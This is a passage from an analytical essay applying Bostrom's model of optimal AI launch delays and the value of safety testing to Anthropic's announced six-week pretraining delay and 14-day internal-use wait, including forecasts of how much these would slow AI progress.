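Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The formula gives these results:

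| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait if the risk is 5% | Best wait if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 8 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 15 months |

With a 20% risk, the wait is longest at the middle rate of progress. If progress is slow, waiting adds little safety, and if it is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work.

In a later version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly. The best policy is then usually to pause for a few months or a few years before deploying it.

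Bostrom also models mitigation and measurement separately, with a starting risk that is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. Before any safety work, one pass would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%.

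With tests available, the best plan is a rule that sets the launch date based on the results, instead of a fixed date. A system launches early if it keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. Testing can therefore save time for a developer that would otherwise wait out a fixed pause, and the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) for the tests should include that saving. The benefit disappears if the decision-maker won't let the results change the date.

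The recommended waits depend heavily on whose interests count. For Bostrom, delay is bad mainly because about 170,000 people die every day, and a successful launch could save some of them. Somebody who also counted future generations would usually accept a much longer wait, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living, while a delay would harm them comparatively little. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work.

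### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company is delaying it by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects its weights from theft. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

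Most of this is mitigation, so the EVPI is not a ceiling on the delay's possible value. But the delay may also include some measurement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if needed, so what the company learns by January could change its decision.

As well as delaying pretraining, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects that include alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that developers need to slow down, but that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. The announcement calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few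 months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a much smaller effect on AI progress. In its model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Both views could be right, because six weeks may matter a lot to a company's market position while barely changing when the technology arrives.

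Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland expects that keeping this wait as AI takes over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That estimate also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not an independent check. But on these estimates, a two-week wait after each model gains more time than a single six-week delay before training.

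Bostrom's model suggests that Anthropic might gain more safety from six weeks at a later stage, when researchers can examine the finished AI model. This argument is less convincing for security, because thieves can steal an AI model's weights as soon as they exist, so protection has to be ready before training starts.

To judge the delay by its ENBS, an analyst would need at least these figures:

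- The decisions that Anthropic's findings could change by January, and how likely the findings are to change them.
- How often the evidence would be wrong, and what each kind of mistake would cost.
- The profit that Anthropic would lose, and the benefits that its customers would lose, if the next model came out later.
- What the reassigned employees would have produced in their previous jobs.
- How rivals would respond, and how that would change the risk from their models.

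The analyst would also need to know what Anthropic would have done without the delay. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, both the costs and the benefits of the delay are smaller than they look.

Even a complete ENBS would cover only what Anthropic learns. The value of the mitigation depends on how much six weeks of work reduces the chance of theft or misalignment, and on how much harm either would cause. If the estimate of two to three days is roughly right, the delay gives the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare, so the case for the delay depends mainly on whether the six weeks of work succeed.
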